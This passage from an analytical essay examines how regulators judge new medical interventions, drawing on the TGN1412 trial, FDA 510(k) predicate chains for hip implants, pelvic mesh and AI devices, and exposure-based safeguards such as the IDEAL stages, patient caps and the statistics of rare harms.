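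The government appointed an expert group under Professor Gordon Duff to investigate. *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*, in Science|Business, reports that the group found no evidence of any cause for the reaction other than the antibody's action on its intended target. According to Applied Clinical Trials, the group's final report largely cleared the drug's manufacture and administration and blamed inadequate prediction. The response in humans was far stronger than anyone had expected.

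The animal tests misled TeGenero because the monkeys lacked part of the mechanism. The company had chosen macaques, whose CD28 closely resembles the human version. British researchers later found that one type of T cell that responds strongly to TGN1412 in humans lacks CD28 in macaques, so those cells could not react to the drug at any dose. The 500-fold safety margin therefore gave the volunteers much less protection than it seemed to.

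Tests on human cells had not clearly shown the danger either. In standard laboratory tests, the antibody was dissolved in liquid and produced little reaction. Scientists reproduced the cytokine release only after the trial, when they fixed the antibody to a surface. A test on cells from the right species can therefore still miss a harm if its setup leaves out the cause.

TGN1412 was given in a formal study, with a protocol and approval from an ethics committee and the UK regulator, so requiring formal study for new mechanisms would not by itself have protected the six men. They needed a study with a lower dose and enough time between dosing the first volunteer and the second.

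### Risk factors for first trials in humans

The expert group's interim report advised investigators running similar trials to give the first dose to one person and wait for any reaction before treating another, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. If the investigators at Northwick Park had done this, they would probably have harmed one man instead of six. The final report, summarised in PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*, also called for outside expert advice on higher-risk drugs, careful thought about whether healthy volunteers were suitable, and a broader approach to calculating doses. Investigators had often worked down from the highest dose that animals tolerated. They could also work up from the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans, which would be a safer starting point if the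 animals were insensitive to the drug.

The Royal Society's *Expert Scientific Group* (2006), a summary of its response to the inquiry, calls for exceptional care with three groups of drugs: very novel biological molecules, drugs whose action is highly specific to one species, and new drugs aimed at the immune system. It cites limited previous experience with such drugs. TGN1412 belonged to all three groups, and investigators could have known this before treating anyone.

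European regulators first issued guidance on first-in-human trials in 2007. The current edition, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early* (2017), lists several sources of uncertainty about a new drug: how it works, the nature of its target, whether biomarkers (measurable signs of its effects) are available, how relevant the animal models are, and what safety studies in those animals have found. The people in the trial can add to the risk, for example through genetic differences that affect the target or how their bodies process the drug.

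The agency asks sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, to justify their choice of animals. Sponsors may compare animals and humans on how strongly the drug binds to its target, where in the body the target occurs, and what cells do after the drug binds. The agency warns that a close match between the animal and human target molecules does not guarantee similar effects, and TGN1412 is a clear example. If no suitable species exists, sponsors can consider animals modified to carry the human target. For biotechnology products, the agency discourages tests in irrelevant species because sponsors may misinterpret the results.

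A drug that acts only on humans is harder to assess in advance, so the agency asks for an in-depth risk assessment and a cautious trial, without assuming that such a drug is always more dangerous. It is sensible to treat a new mechanism the same way, because investigators have reason to trust earlier results less when a mechanism is new, even if they have no specific reason to expect harm.

The guideline covers all new chemical and biological drugs, including those with familiar mechanisms, so a developer doesn't have to show that a drug is radically new before studying it formally. The mechanism does affect the animal tests, the starting dose and the precautions between volunteers. Surgeons, by contrast, face few regulatory requirements when they introduce a new technique, according to the Royal College of Surgeons of England.

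### The US criteria for gene transfer

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, once made newness an explicit reason for extra review of gene transfer trials. In gene transfer, doctors put genetic material into a patient's cells, usually using a carrier called a vector, such as a modified virus. For decades, the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee discussed proposed human trials in public, while local review bodies and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carried out their own checks.

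In April 2016 the NIH limited these discussions to exceptional cases. Normally, a local review body had to decide that a protocol would benefit significantly from the committee's advice, and the protocol had to meet at least one of three criteria:

- It used a vector, genetic material or delivery method for the first time in humans, so the risk was unknown.
- It relied on safety data from a new preclinical model whose value nobody had confirmed.
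- It involved possible toxic effects that were not widely known, which could make the protocol difficult for local reviewers to assess.

The first criterion tests whether an intervention is new in kind, and a reviewer can apply it without estimating a complication rate. It is also more precise than "altogether new", because it names the parts of the intervention that count. The second criterion deals with the evidence rather than the treatment. A similar rule for drugs would probably have missed the problem with TGN1412, though, because macaques were a familiar animal model despite being a poor match for that drug.

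The criteria lasted three years. In 2018 the heads of the NIH and the FDA argued that the risks of gene therapy no longer seemed unusual or unpredictable enough to need special oversight. They also wanted to remove duplication between the two agencies. In April 2019 the NIH ended the committee's review of individual protocols, renamed the committee, and widened its role to advising on emerging biotechnologies. The FDA and local bodies still review gene-transfer trials.

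Their argument was about the whole field, in which doctors had by then treated many patients. A particular vector could still be entirely new to humans, and under the 2016 criteria its risk would have been just as unknown in 2020 as in 2017. Experience with other vectors helps predict what a new one will do only to the extent that they work the same way.

### Old parts and familiar mechanisms

The objection that every new thing has old parts applies to drugs as well as operations. Before the TGN1412 trial, doctors had used antibodies for years, and immunologists already knew about CD28, this antibody's target. A reviewer who looked at the antibody and its target separately might have found little new, but the way this antibody activated T cells was new to human trials. The economist Joseph Schumpeter's phrase "new combinations", which Birchley, Huxtable and colleagues mention, fits such cases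 better than "new". A part's good record is useful evidence only if the part will behave the same way in the new combination.

Before keyhole gallbladder removal, surgeons had long removed gallbladders through open incisions and had used laparoscopes elsewhere in the body. The Royal College of Surgeons of England reports that injuries to the common bile duct, which were rare in open surgery, became 15 times as frequent with the keyhole operation. American surgeons had already adopted it widely when a registry of complications revealed the increase. With a laparoscope, surgeons no longer see and handle the organs directly, so the low injury rate in open surgery was a poor guide to the risk of the keyhole operation. Under the Macquarie definition, the operation would have counted as new before anyone performed it, because the definition's examples include using a laparoscope for an operation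 that surgeons usually perform without one.

A familiar mechanism can also give false reassurance. In January 2016, in Rennes, France, researchers gave healthy volunteers repeated doses of a drug that blocks the enzyme fatty acid amide hydrolase. One man died and five others went to hospital, four of them with similar neurological symptoms. Other companies had already given people drugs that block the same enzyme, without comparable harm. Scientists later found that the Rennes drug also acted on several other enzymes, though they have not proved that this caused the injuries. Research Professional News' *Guidance for early clinical trials changed following death* (2017) reports that investigators found shortcomings in how the trial was run, and that the European Medicines Agency revised its guideline afterwards.

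The Rennes drug is evidence against using newness as the only test. Its intended mechanism was familiar, so a committee that studied only new mechanisms might have let it through. But it also supports the reasoning behind the test, because earlier drugs were a reliable guide to the new one only if it had no other important effects. Reviewers therefore need to ask both whether a drug's main mechanism is familiar and what else the drug does. For a new molecule, they often can't answer the second question until investigators have tested it in people.

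## Distance from a validated precedent

Some regulators have a rule for judging a new intervention by the record of an older one. If the new intervention is similar enough to an accepted one for that record to apply, it can go ahead with little or no testing in patients. If no accepted intervention is close enough, the new one has to be studied. The reviewer only has to decide how far a device is from a named precedent, not whether it is new in kind.

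The 510(k) route, named after a section of US law, is the fullest working version of this rule. It is a way to bring medical devices to the American market. The lawyer Jeffrey Shapiro writes in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* that about 98% of the devices that need review before sale take this route. Manufacturers made more than 3,000 510(k) submissions in 2022, according to *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (2024).

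### The substantial-equivalence test

Under a 1976 law, the FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control they need. A new device goes automatically into class III, the strictest, where the manufacturer normally has to prove that the device is safe and effective. The manufacturer can avoid this by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally marketed. By default, then, a new device needs a full evaluation unless a precedent makes one unnecessary.

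The FDA sets out the test as a flowchart in *The 510(k) Program* (2014), its guidance for manufacturers and its own staff.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the predicate legally marketed? | Continue | Fail |
| Do the two devices have the same intended use? | Continue | Fail |
| Do they have the same technological characteristics? | Clear | Continue |
| Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | Fail | Continue |
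| Are the methods for testing the differences acceptable? | Continue | Fail |
| Do the data show equivalence? | Clear | Fail |

A device's intended use is its general purpose. Two devices can share an intended use even if their labels name different diseases or patients. The intended use becomes new when that difference raises a safety or effectiveness problem that the predicate (the already cleared device used for comparison) didn't have, or could make an existing problem much worse. For example, the FDA had cleared a surgical device for destroying heart tissue, and the manufacturer then wanted to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The FDA decided that this was a new intended use. Surgeons would have to destroy tissue in a long, maze-like pattern, which increases the risk of damaging the heart's electrical system, and evidence that the device could destroy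 tissue didn't show that it would cure atrial fibrillation.

The question about technology covers significant changes in materials, design, energy source or other features. Such changes are common, and a device can still pass if reviewers would ask the same safety questions about it as about the predicate. For example, a new knee implant might have a different coating from its predicate. Reviewers would ask of either coating whether the body tolerates it and whether it affects how the implant is fixed to the bone, so the new implant goes on to testing. A laser for dissecting embryos fails if its predicate is a mechanical tool, because reviewers would need to ask whether the laser could overheat the embryo, and that question doesn't apply to the mechanical tool.

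This part of the test therefore depends on whether a change introduces a new kind of hazard, so a coating with very different chemistry can pass and a small change can fail. The size of the difference matters later, because the FDA expects more evidence when larger differences could affect safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers usually supply laboratory tests, and the agency's main device office asks for clinical data in fewer than 10% of submissions.

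If a device has no valid predicate, has a new intended use or raises different questions, it stays in class III. The manufacturer must then either apply for premarket approval, which requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness, or, if the device is eligible, make a De Novo request asking the FDA to put it in a lower class. A manufacturer whose device fails only because the data are inadequate can submit a new 510(k) with better data. The FDA rarely rejects a device for raising different questions, and only about 10% of its rejections are for a new intended use.

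### How chains of precedents drift

Suppose each new version of an implant is 5% stiffer than the last, and each manufacturer cites the previous version as its predicate. After ten new versions, the implant is about 63% stiffer than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no reviewer had to accept a change of more than 5%. In general, n steps that each increase a property by a fraction d increase it by a total of (1 + d)ⁿ − 1. Seven steps of 5% increase stiffness by 41%, and fifteen steps more than double it.

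Changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. Five increases of 5% and five decreases of 5% leave a property about 1% below its original value. Drift is therefore most likely when manufacturers have a lasting reason to keep changing a property in the same direction, such as surgeons' preference for smaller devices.

The FDA requires a device with different technology to be as safe and effective as a legally marketed one, but risk can still rise along the chain because small increases are almost impossible to detect. Suppose the original implant fails in 2% of patients and each new version raises the failure rate by a twentieth, so that the second version fails in 2.1%. A trial with the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect) would need about 315,000 patients in each group to detect that difference. After ten versions the failure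 rate is about 3.3%, and a trial against the original would need only about 2,500 patients in each group. Comparing each version only with its predecessor can therefore miss an increase in failures that a comparison with the original could reveal, and the same would be true of AI models.

In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) describe how repeated clearances can lead to a device that looks nothing like the one anyone had scientific evidence for. They traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, and found 50 devices with 15 product codes, the labels the FDA uses for types of device. Besides earlier robots, the ancestors include instruments for keyhole surgery, machines that freeze tissue, and a positioning system that the FDA groups with operating tables.

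The robot's history shows that a chain can also contain large jumps, because a manufacturer can combine features of several familiar devices in one new product. A reviewer can use product codes to quickly find where the type of device changed, but would still have to compare the devices to judge whether the change made the device more dangerous.

Drift matters more because the first device in a chain may never have been thoroughly tested. A predicate only has to be legally marketed, so it can be a device sold before 28 May 1976, when manufacturers didn't have to prove safety or effectiveness, or one that itself came through the 510(k) route. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* notes that the Supreme Court concluded in 1996 that the process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA replies that safety and effectiveness underlie every decision about equivalence, and that it relies partly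 on its earlier finding of reasonable assurance that the predicate is safe. That is a good answer if the earlier finding rested on evidence about patients, but if it rested on another comparison, the reviewer has to go further back to find such evidence.

### A metal hip and a surgical mesh

The best-known case is the ASR XL, a hip replacement made by DePuy in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh and colleagues (2013) traced its predicates back more than five decades and found 95 different devices. They point out that many predicates have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that surgeons no longer use some of them because of poor results.

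According to Lefkovich and Rothenberg, the ASR XL hip implant combined three features, which the manufacturer compared with different predicates. Nobody ran a clinical trial of the combination. The implant shed particles, and a recall followed. Leland Kim of the University of California, San Francisco reports that the rate of repeat surgery for metal-on-metal hips was often at least four times that for traditional ones. In the Australian joint registry, the ASR's high rate of repeat operations was evident after nine months. Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, think a clinical trial might have found the problem.

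The FDA's 2014 guidance rules out "split predicates", where a manufacturer takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another with a different use. But manufacturers may combine features from several predicates that share an intended use. The FDA's example is a dialysis catheter with an outer section like one predicate's and a tip like another's. Combining the two parts is reasonable if they don't affect each other, but their separate records can't show whether they do. The same is true of the familiar drugs that Paul Marik combined.

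The main change with surgical mesh was where surgeons put it. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* describes how the ProteGen sling, a mesh for the pelvic floor, reached the market with Mersilene mesh as its predicate. Mersilene was a polyester mesh for repairing hernias, and nobody had tested it in the pelvic floor. Later pelvic meshes used ProteGen as their predicate. In 1999 the FDA asked manufacturers of new meshes for data on tensile and bursting strength, but not on how the material stood up to repeated strain. Researchers knew little at the time about the mechanical properties of the pelvic floor, so nobody could say which laboratory results would make a mesh suitable for it.

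In 2017 Carl Heneghan and colleagues searched FDA records for the meshes that surgeons insert through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder drop out of place. They found 61 devices whose clearance ultimately relied on two earlier products, Mersilene and ProteGen. They found no clinical trial evidence for any of these devices at the time of clearance. Randomised trials appeared a median of five years later, and in one case after 14 years.

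Heneghan's group also looked at what happened when the FDA demanded studies afterwards. The agency issued 119 such orders in 2012. In 79 cases the manufacturer took the device off the market, and in 26 the device's stated use changed. Only seven studies, covering 11 orders, were recruiting patients, and none had reported outcomes. The FDA moved transvaginal prolapse mesh into class III in 2016, and in April 2019 it ordered manufacturers to stop selling it, as The BMJ reported.

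The FDA's current guidance lists use in a different part of the body among the changes most likely to create a new intended use. A reviewer who applied that guidance strictly would probably have rejected a hernia mesh as the precedent for a pelvic sling, so the test's weakness in this case was partly due to how reviewers applied it.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the predicates of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, as far back as the records allowed. Each mesh typically cited one predicate but had a median of 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Six meshes from before 1976 were the ancestors of 97% of the devices, and Mersilene alone had 183 descendants. The public summaries for the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each contained no clinical data.

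### Predicates with a record of recalls

A flaw in a predicate can pass to the devices that copy it. Zargar and Carr found that 12 (16%) of the 74 recent meshes with known predicates descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for serious design or material flaws. The three had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls, long enough for other manufacturers to cite them. But a descendant doesn't necessarily share the flaw, because a later manufacturer may have changed the part that failed.

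The FDA can't accept a predicate that it has removed from the market or that a court has found misbranded or adulterated. Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, so a recalled device can often still serve as a predicate. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined the 156 510(k) devices that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44%) had cited a predicate that also had a Class I recall.

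Successful devices may cite recalled predicates just as often, so that percentage doesn't show that recalled predicates are dangerous. Kadakia and colleagues compared devices descended from recalled predicates with devices descended from similar predicates that had no such recall. The first group was 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4). Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but causes other than inherited flaws could. A company with poor quality control may cite its own earlier products, and some types of device may fail more often whoever makes them.

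A companion study, reported by MedTech Dive, found that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled. Devices with older predicates had fewer recalls. One likely reason is that people have had more time to find an older device's faults, which would make it a better precedent than a newer one.

### AI-enabled medical devices

Software can change more quickly than a hip implant, and its predicate may perform a different task. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) traced the predicates of the AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate that used no AI. The AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates, especially in radiology. An algorithm's accuracy at one task may be a poor guide to its accuracy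 at another, even if both tasks help doctors read scans.

The pattern had changed little by 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised that year, of which 159 used the 510(k) route. Those 159 devices cited 141 different main predicates, 50 of which used no AI. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, which leaves little time for rare errors to appear.

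Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* later found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%), typically a little over a year after authorisation. There is some evidence that testing helps. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues matched AI devices to the recall database. According to *PROACTIVE-AI*, they found that devices with no reported clinical validation had more recalls each, and larger ones, than devices that developers had validated on patient data.

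### The case for the route

In a 1986 memorandum, *Premarket Notification Review Program*, the FDA argued that most new devices are modest variations on old ones, and that fully evaluating each would delay useful products and burden manufacturers. It also warned that judging equivalence too broadly would let devices with new risks reach the market without adequate control.

The time saved can be large. Among the AI devices of 2024, the median review took 151 days by the 510(k) route and 372 days by De Novo. Only nine devices took the De Novo route, and they were presumably harder to assess, so procedure probably doesn't account for all of the difference. Premarket approval also costs more and takes longer than a 510(k), according to *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*.

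Most cleared devices are never recalled. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* cites a study in which 11% of devices cleared between 2003 and 2018 later had a recall in one of the two more serious classes. Plastic surgery devices have a better record. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found recalls of any class for 6.2% of 3,194 devices and Class I recalls for 0.3%.

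These figures are good evidence that the route doesn't usually let through devices with obvious defects, but weaker evidence that the devices work. A useless device may stay on sale for years without being recalled, and some recalls are for problems like packaging that don't make the device itself unsafe. The scoping review describes a random sample of 1,000 cleared devices, of which only 17.5% had any published research.

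Stricter review doesn't prevent every recall either. Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices that had gone through premarket approval, and RAPS reports that most features of the devices and their trials didn't predict which ones would have serious recalls. The researchers concluded that regulators need to keep monitoring devices after approval. The study didn't include devices that had reached the market by the 510(k) route, so it can't show that trials are useless.

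### Proposed repairs

Joseph Ross, one of the researchers on the recalled-predicate study, told Medical Xpress that Congress would have to act to stop manufacturers from using recalled devices as predicates. A ban would not affect devices that had cited a predicate before its recall. The FDA would need to trace those devices and their descendants and check which ones share the flaw. The Oxford researchers also want manufacturers to produce evidence of safety and effectiveness before full authorisation, and want registries for all implants, with a unique identifier for each device.

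Reviewers could limit drift by comparing every new device with a fixed original as well as with its immediate predicate, and capping the total change. With a cap of 20%, the implant that gets 5% stiffer each time could pass three times, when it would be 16% stiffer than the original. The fourth version would be 22% stiffer and would need a study. If the study went well, that version could become the new reference point, so manufacturers wouldn't have to keep comparing new devices with an obsolete one.

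The reference point would have to be a device with good clinical evidence. Comparing today's meshes with Mersilene would show how much they had changed, but not whether Mersilene was safe in the pelvis. A numerical limit would also work only for properties that can be measured, such as stiffness. Reviewers would still have to decide whether other changes, such as moving a mesh from the abdominal wall to the pelvic floor, raise different questions.

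For AI-enabled devices, the FDA already lets developers ask for authorisation in advance for specified updates to their algorithms, under a predetermined change control plan. Reviewers can then consider a series of changes together instead of one at a time as each is ready. The plan can't cover changes that nobody foresaw, and few developers have used one so far. Of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, 28 (17%) had a plan in their public summaries.

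A plan prevents drift better if it holds each update to a fixed standard instead of comparing it only with the previous version. Suppose a program finds 90% of tumours on a fixed set of scans. If each update may find up to two percentage points fewer than the last, ten updates could bring the figure down to 70%. Requiring every update to find at least 88% would limit the total drop on those scans to two points. Doctors would need published accuracy figures to check that a developer had kept to such a limit, but only 29% of the 2024 summaries gave both the share of diseased patients the device correctly identified and the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared.

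## The number of people exposed

An implant that differs only slightly from its precedent can still harm many people if enough surgeons use it. Some ethicists and surgeons therefore think formal study becomes necessary as an intervention spreads, even if it departed only slightly from standard practice. Their criterion is exposure, the number of people an intervention can affect, including those who did not choose it. A committee can often estimate that number without deciding how new the intervention is.

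### How stents spread

The main argument for counting people comes from Earl's idea of runaway diffusion, the wide adoption of a harmful or useless intervention. Clinicians who devise a treatment tend to believe in it, and so do patients who badly want it to work. Formal research has controls that correct for these biases, which ordinary care mostly lacks. Reports of success persuade other clinicians, patient groups and hospitals to put money and political effort into the treatment, and small favourable studies speed up its adoption. Earl grants that rigorous research sometimes leads to runaway diffusion too, but he thinks innovative practice is more likely to.

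Most of the people harmed are not the innovator's own patients. Earl observes that protecting the first people who received stents might have done little for later patients, who suffered side effects or went without effective alternatives. Their doctors' enthusiasm probably also led them to expect too much, which weakened their consent. Angioplasty, also called percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), widens a narrowed artery, usually with a stent. A trial investigator quoted in Healio's *ORBITA puts spotlight on PCI vs. sham procedure* (2017) says doctors perform more than 500,000 of these procedures a year for stable angina, the predictable chest pain caused by narrowed arteries. At that volume, a complication in one patient in 100 would affect 5,000 people a year.

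*Optimal medical therapy with or without PCI for stable coronary disease* (2007) reported the results of the COURAGE trial about two decades after the first stents. Between 1999 and 2004, investigators at 50 American and Canadian centres gave 2,287 patients intensive drug treatment and lifestyle advice, and randomly assigned half of them to have PCI as well. Over a median of 4.6 years, 19.0% of the patients assigned to PCI died or had a heart attack, against 18.5% of the others. PCI did relieve symptoms for a while. According to NEJM Clinician, 66% of the PCI group and 58% of the others were free of angina after one year, but by five years the gap had shrunk to two percentage points.

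Patients who know they have had a procedure may feel better for that reason alone. The British trial *Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)* therefore compared stenting with a placebo procedure. Investigators spent six weeks adjusting the drugs of patients with one severely narrowed artery, then randomised 200 of them. Six weeks later, the stented patients' exercise time had improved by 16.6 seconds more than the placebo group's, a difference that could have been due to chance.

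Earl concludes that stenting is no better than a placebo even for chest pain, but a trial published after his article shows that this is too broad. In *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina*, Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues (2023) asked patients to stop their angina drugs before randomising 301 of them. After 12 weeks, about 40% of the stented patients were free of angina, compared with 15% of the placebo group. The stented patients also lasted about a minute longer on a treadmill. Stents therefore help some patients who take little or no angina medication. But their use as a first treatment spread too far, as did the belief that they would prevent heart attacks in stable disease.

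### Vitamin C for sepsis

Researchers tested Paul Marik's vitamin C combination much sooner. In *Hydrocortisone, Vitamin C, and Thiamine for the Treatment of Severe Sepsis* (2017), Marik and his colleagues compared only 47 patients who received the combination at his hospital over seven months with 47 patients from the seven months before. Mortality fell from 40.4% (19 deaths) in the earlier group to 8.5% (4 deaths) in the later one. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap that size, though causes other than the combination remained possible.

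Other hospitals soon copied the treatment. *Use of Hydrocortisone, Ascorbic Acid, and Thiamine in Adults with Septic Shock*, by Vail, Wunsch and colleagues, reports that the share of patients with septic shock who received it rose nearly ninetyfold, from 0.03% before Marik's paper to 2.65% by mid-2018. Among patients who received the combination early, 28.2% died, compared with 19.7% of the others. Doctors may have reserved it for sicker patients, but the odds of death were still 17% higher after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

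Three randomised trials followed:

- **VITAMINS.** *Effect of Vitamin C, Hydrocortisone, and Thiamine vs Hydrocortisone Alone* (2020) covers 216 patients with septic shock in Australia, New Zealand and Brazil. Everyone received hydrocortisone, and half also received vitamin C and thiamine. The additions did not help patients come off blood-pressure drugs sooner. After 90 days, 28.6% of the patients on the combination had died, against 24.5% of those on hydrocortisone alone, which could easily be chance.
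- **VICTAS.** Sevransky, Rothman and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Vitamin C, Thiamine, and Hydrocortisone on Ventilator- and Vasopressor-Free Days*, compared the whole combination with a placebo at 43 American hospitals, although about a third of patients in each group also received steroids from their own doctors. After 30 days, 22% of the treated patients and 24% of the placebo group had died. The investigators had planned for up to 2,000 patients, but they had to stop at 501 when the funder changed its priorities.
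- **LOVIT.** Lamontagne, Masse and colleagues (2022), in *Intravenous Vitamin C in Adults with Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit*, gave 872 patients either vitamin C alone or a placebo. By day 28, 44.5% of the vitamin C group had died or still needed organ support, against 38.5% of the placebo group.

VICTAS, with about 250 patients in each group, was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Its result is compatible with a mortality rate anywhere from roughly nine percentage points lower to five points higher on the combination, which does rule out anything like the 32-point fall at Marik's hospital. In LOVIT, there was one extra bad outcome for every 17 patients treated. Among Marik's 47 patients, that would have been about three people, too few for any doctor to notice on the ward.

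Some disagreement remains. *Vitamin C for sepsis*, a later review, cites a reanalysis that estimated a 99% probability that vitamin C harms patients who need blood-pressure drugs, but it also cites recent studies that found lower mortality in narrower groups, such as patients on ventilators. *Intravenous Vitamin C in Severe Sepsis* describes a pooled analysis of eight trials in which high doses reduced early deaths from sepsis but not from septic shock. Even so, within about five years of Marik's paper, doctors had good evidence against routine use of the combination, and most had not adopted it.

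### Keyhole gallbladder removal

A beneficial operation can also spread too quickly. Surgeons in Germany and France first removed gallbladders by keyhole surgery in the mid-1980s. American surgeons took it up in 1988, and by 1992 they were removing most gallbladders this way. Patients left hospital sooner and had smaller scars, so many asked for the new operation. Bile duct injuries rose after it was introduced, but it remains the standard operation.

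Many of those injuries happened while surgeons were learning. In 1991 the Southern Surgeons Club, a group of American surgeons, reported on 1,518 keyhole gallbladder removals in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Seven patients (0.5%) had bile duct injuries. The rate was 2.2% among each surgical group's first 13 patients and 0.1% among later patients. If 1,000 groups took up the operation at once, 286 of their first 13,000 patients would have bile duct injuries at the early rate, compared with 13 at the later rate. Slower adoption would give the experienced groups time to train the rest.

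A safer operation may also lead surgeons to operate on more people. Claudia Steiner and colleagues reported in 1994 that deaths per gallbladder operation in Maryland had fallen by about a third since 1989, but total deaths had not fallen because surgeons were doing more operations. A committee that looked only at the risk to each patient would have missed the effect of the additional operations on total deaths.

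### The IDEAL stages

Under the IDEAL scheme for new operations, surgeons should collect more evidence as the number of patients grows. The IDEAL Collaboration's *2019 Update of the IDEAL Framework* sets out six stages. The approximate patient numbers here come partly from a table in Birchley and colleagues.

| Stage | Patients | Surgeons | Main kind of study | Research ethics approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
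| 0: Pre-clinical | None | Very few | Simulators, cadavers, animals | General research standards |
| 1: Idea | Fewer than ten | Very few | Structured case reports | For selected planned operations |
| 2a: Development | Tens | Few | Prospective development study | Yes |
| 2b: Exploration | Hundreds | Many | Multi-centre cohort or pilot trial | Yes |
| 3: Assessment | Hundreds or more | Many | Randomised trial or an alternative | Yes |
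| 4: Long-term monitoring | All who are eligible | All who are eligible | Registry | Mainly consent to use of data |

The numbers are only a rough guide. A surgeon leaves stage 2a when the technique is settled enough for others to copy and she intends no more major changes, whether that takes 20 patients or 80. Before a randomised trial, surgeons from several centres should agree on what the operation consists of, which patients should have it and what to compare it with.

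More people have the operation in stage 4 than in any earlier stage, yet surgeons then need less ethical review than in the middle stages. This is because they should already know how the operation compares with the standard treatment, and a registry can look for rare or late harms. The stages are meant to keep large numbers of people from having an operation before anyone has compared it with the alternative. Stents for stable angina did not meet this standard, because doctors adopted them widely years before the COURAGE trial compared them with medical therapy alone.

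### Patient caps

A stricter rule caps the number of patients who may receive an innovation outside a formal study. Earl cites policies at several health care organisations, including Stanford University Medical Center and Jackson Health System in Miami, with caps ranging from three to ten patients. To continue beyond the cap, a clinician needs a research protocol and a review board's approval. In its 2016 guidelines, since revised, the International Society for Stem Cell Research allowed unproven stem cell treatments outside trials for "at most a very small number of patients", but set no figure.

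Earl thinks caps probably push clinicians towards research sooner, but he rejects them. He argues that no single number suits every innovation, because the right time for a rigorous test depends on the disease, the technology and the clinician's experience. A limit of ten may force a trial before a surgeon has worked out what to test, while a limit of 100 would do little to bring research forward.

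This objection is strong if the study has to be a randomised trial, but much weaker if a stage 2a study is enough, since the surgeon can then keep changing her technique as long as she reports every case. Earl expects this reply and says looser studies would be much less useful against runaway diffusion. He is right that a record of consecutive cases could not have shown that stents failed to prevent heart attacks. But reporting every case stops a surgeon from publishing only her successes, which is one of the ways useless treatments spread.

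His objection on behalf of patients is harder to answer. Someone may want the innovation for good reason but fail to meet a study's entry criteria, live too far away for its appointments, or apply after the study is full. The clinician then cannot offer what she believes is best for that patient. She may also have no money for research, and even a large trial can lose its funding, as VICTAS did. Hospitals could allow reviewers to grant exceptions for individual patients, but if exceptions became routine, the cap would do very little to limit the number of people exposed.

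Caps have two further weaknesses. In the policies Earl describes, the limit no longer applies once the organisation adopts the innovation as its local standard of care. Marik treated three patients before his hospital adopted his treatment as its standard of care, so a cap of three would not have stopped him. A cap at each hospital also doesn't limit the total number of patients exposed. If 1,000 hospitals each allowed ten patients, 10,000 people could receive an untested treatment without any formal study. A shared register of cases would solve that problem, though hospitals would have to agree on which treatments count as the same.

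A clinician also cannot treat the cases allowed under the cap as a safety test, because even 20 cases without complications would reveal little about the true complication rate.

### A harm that strikes one person in 10,000

Rare harms are a problem even for formal studies. If an intervention harms one person in 10,000, the chance of at least one case among n people is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, and the expected number of cases is n/10,000:

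| People who receive it | Expected number harmed | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |

If an intervention seriously harms one in 10,000 patients, a study of 100 patients has a 99% chance of missing the harm, and about 100 people will suffer it if a million receive the intervention. By the rule of three, a study would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Even a study that large would include only about three cases, and doctors might not connect them with the treatment, especially if the harm looks like a common illness.

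Even the best-designed early study can't solve this problem, but gradual release with monitoring can help. Suppose doctors recognise the harm after three cases and stop at once. If use grows in steps and they check the results after each step, they will probably stop after some 30,000 people have received the treatment. If a million people receive it before anyone checks, about 100 will already have been harmed.

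Gradual release works less well when a harm takes years to appear. Suppose 200,000 people start a treatment each year, and it harms about one in 10,000 of them five years later. A million people will have started before doctors see the first cases, and about 100 of them will be harmed even if the treatment stops that day. A release can also happen too fast for anyone to check for harm along the way. A software update can go to every user overnight, and a new AI model can reach millions of people within days.

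### Society as a laboratory

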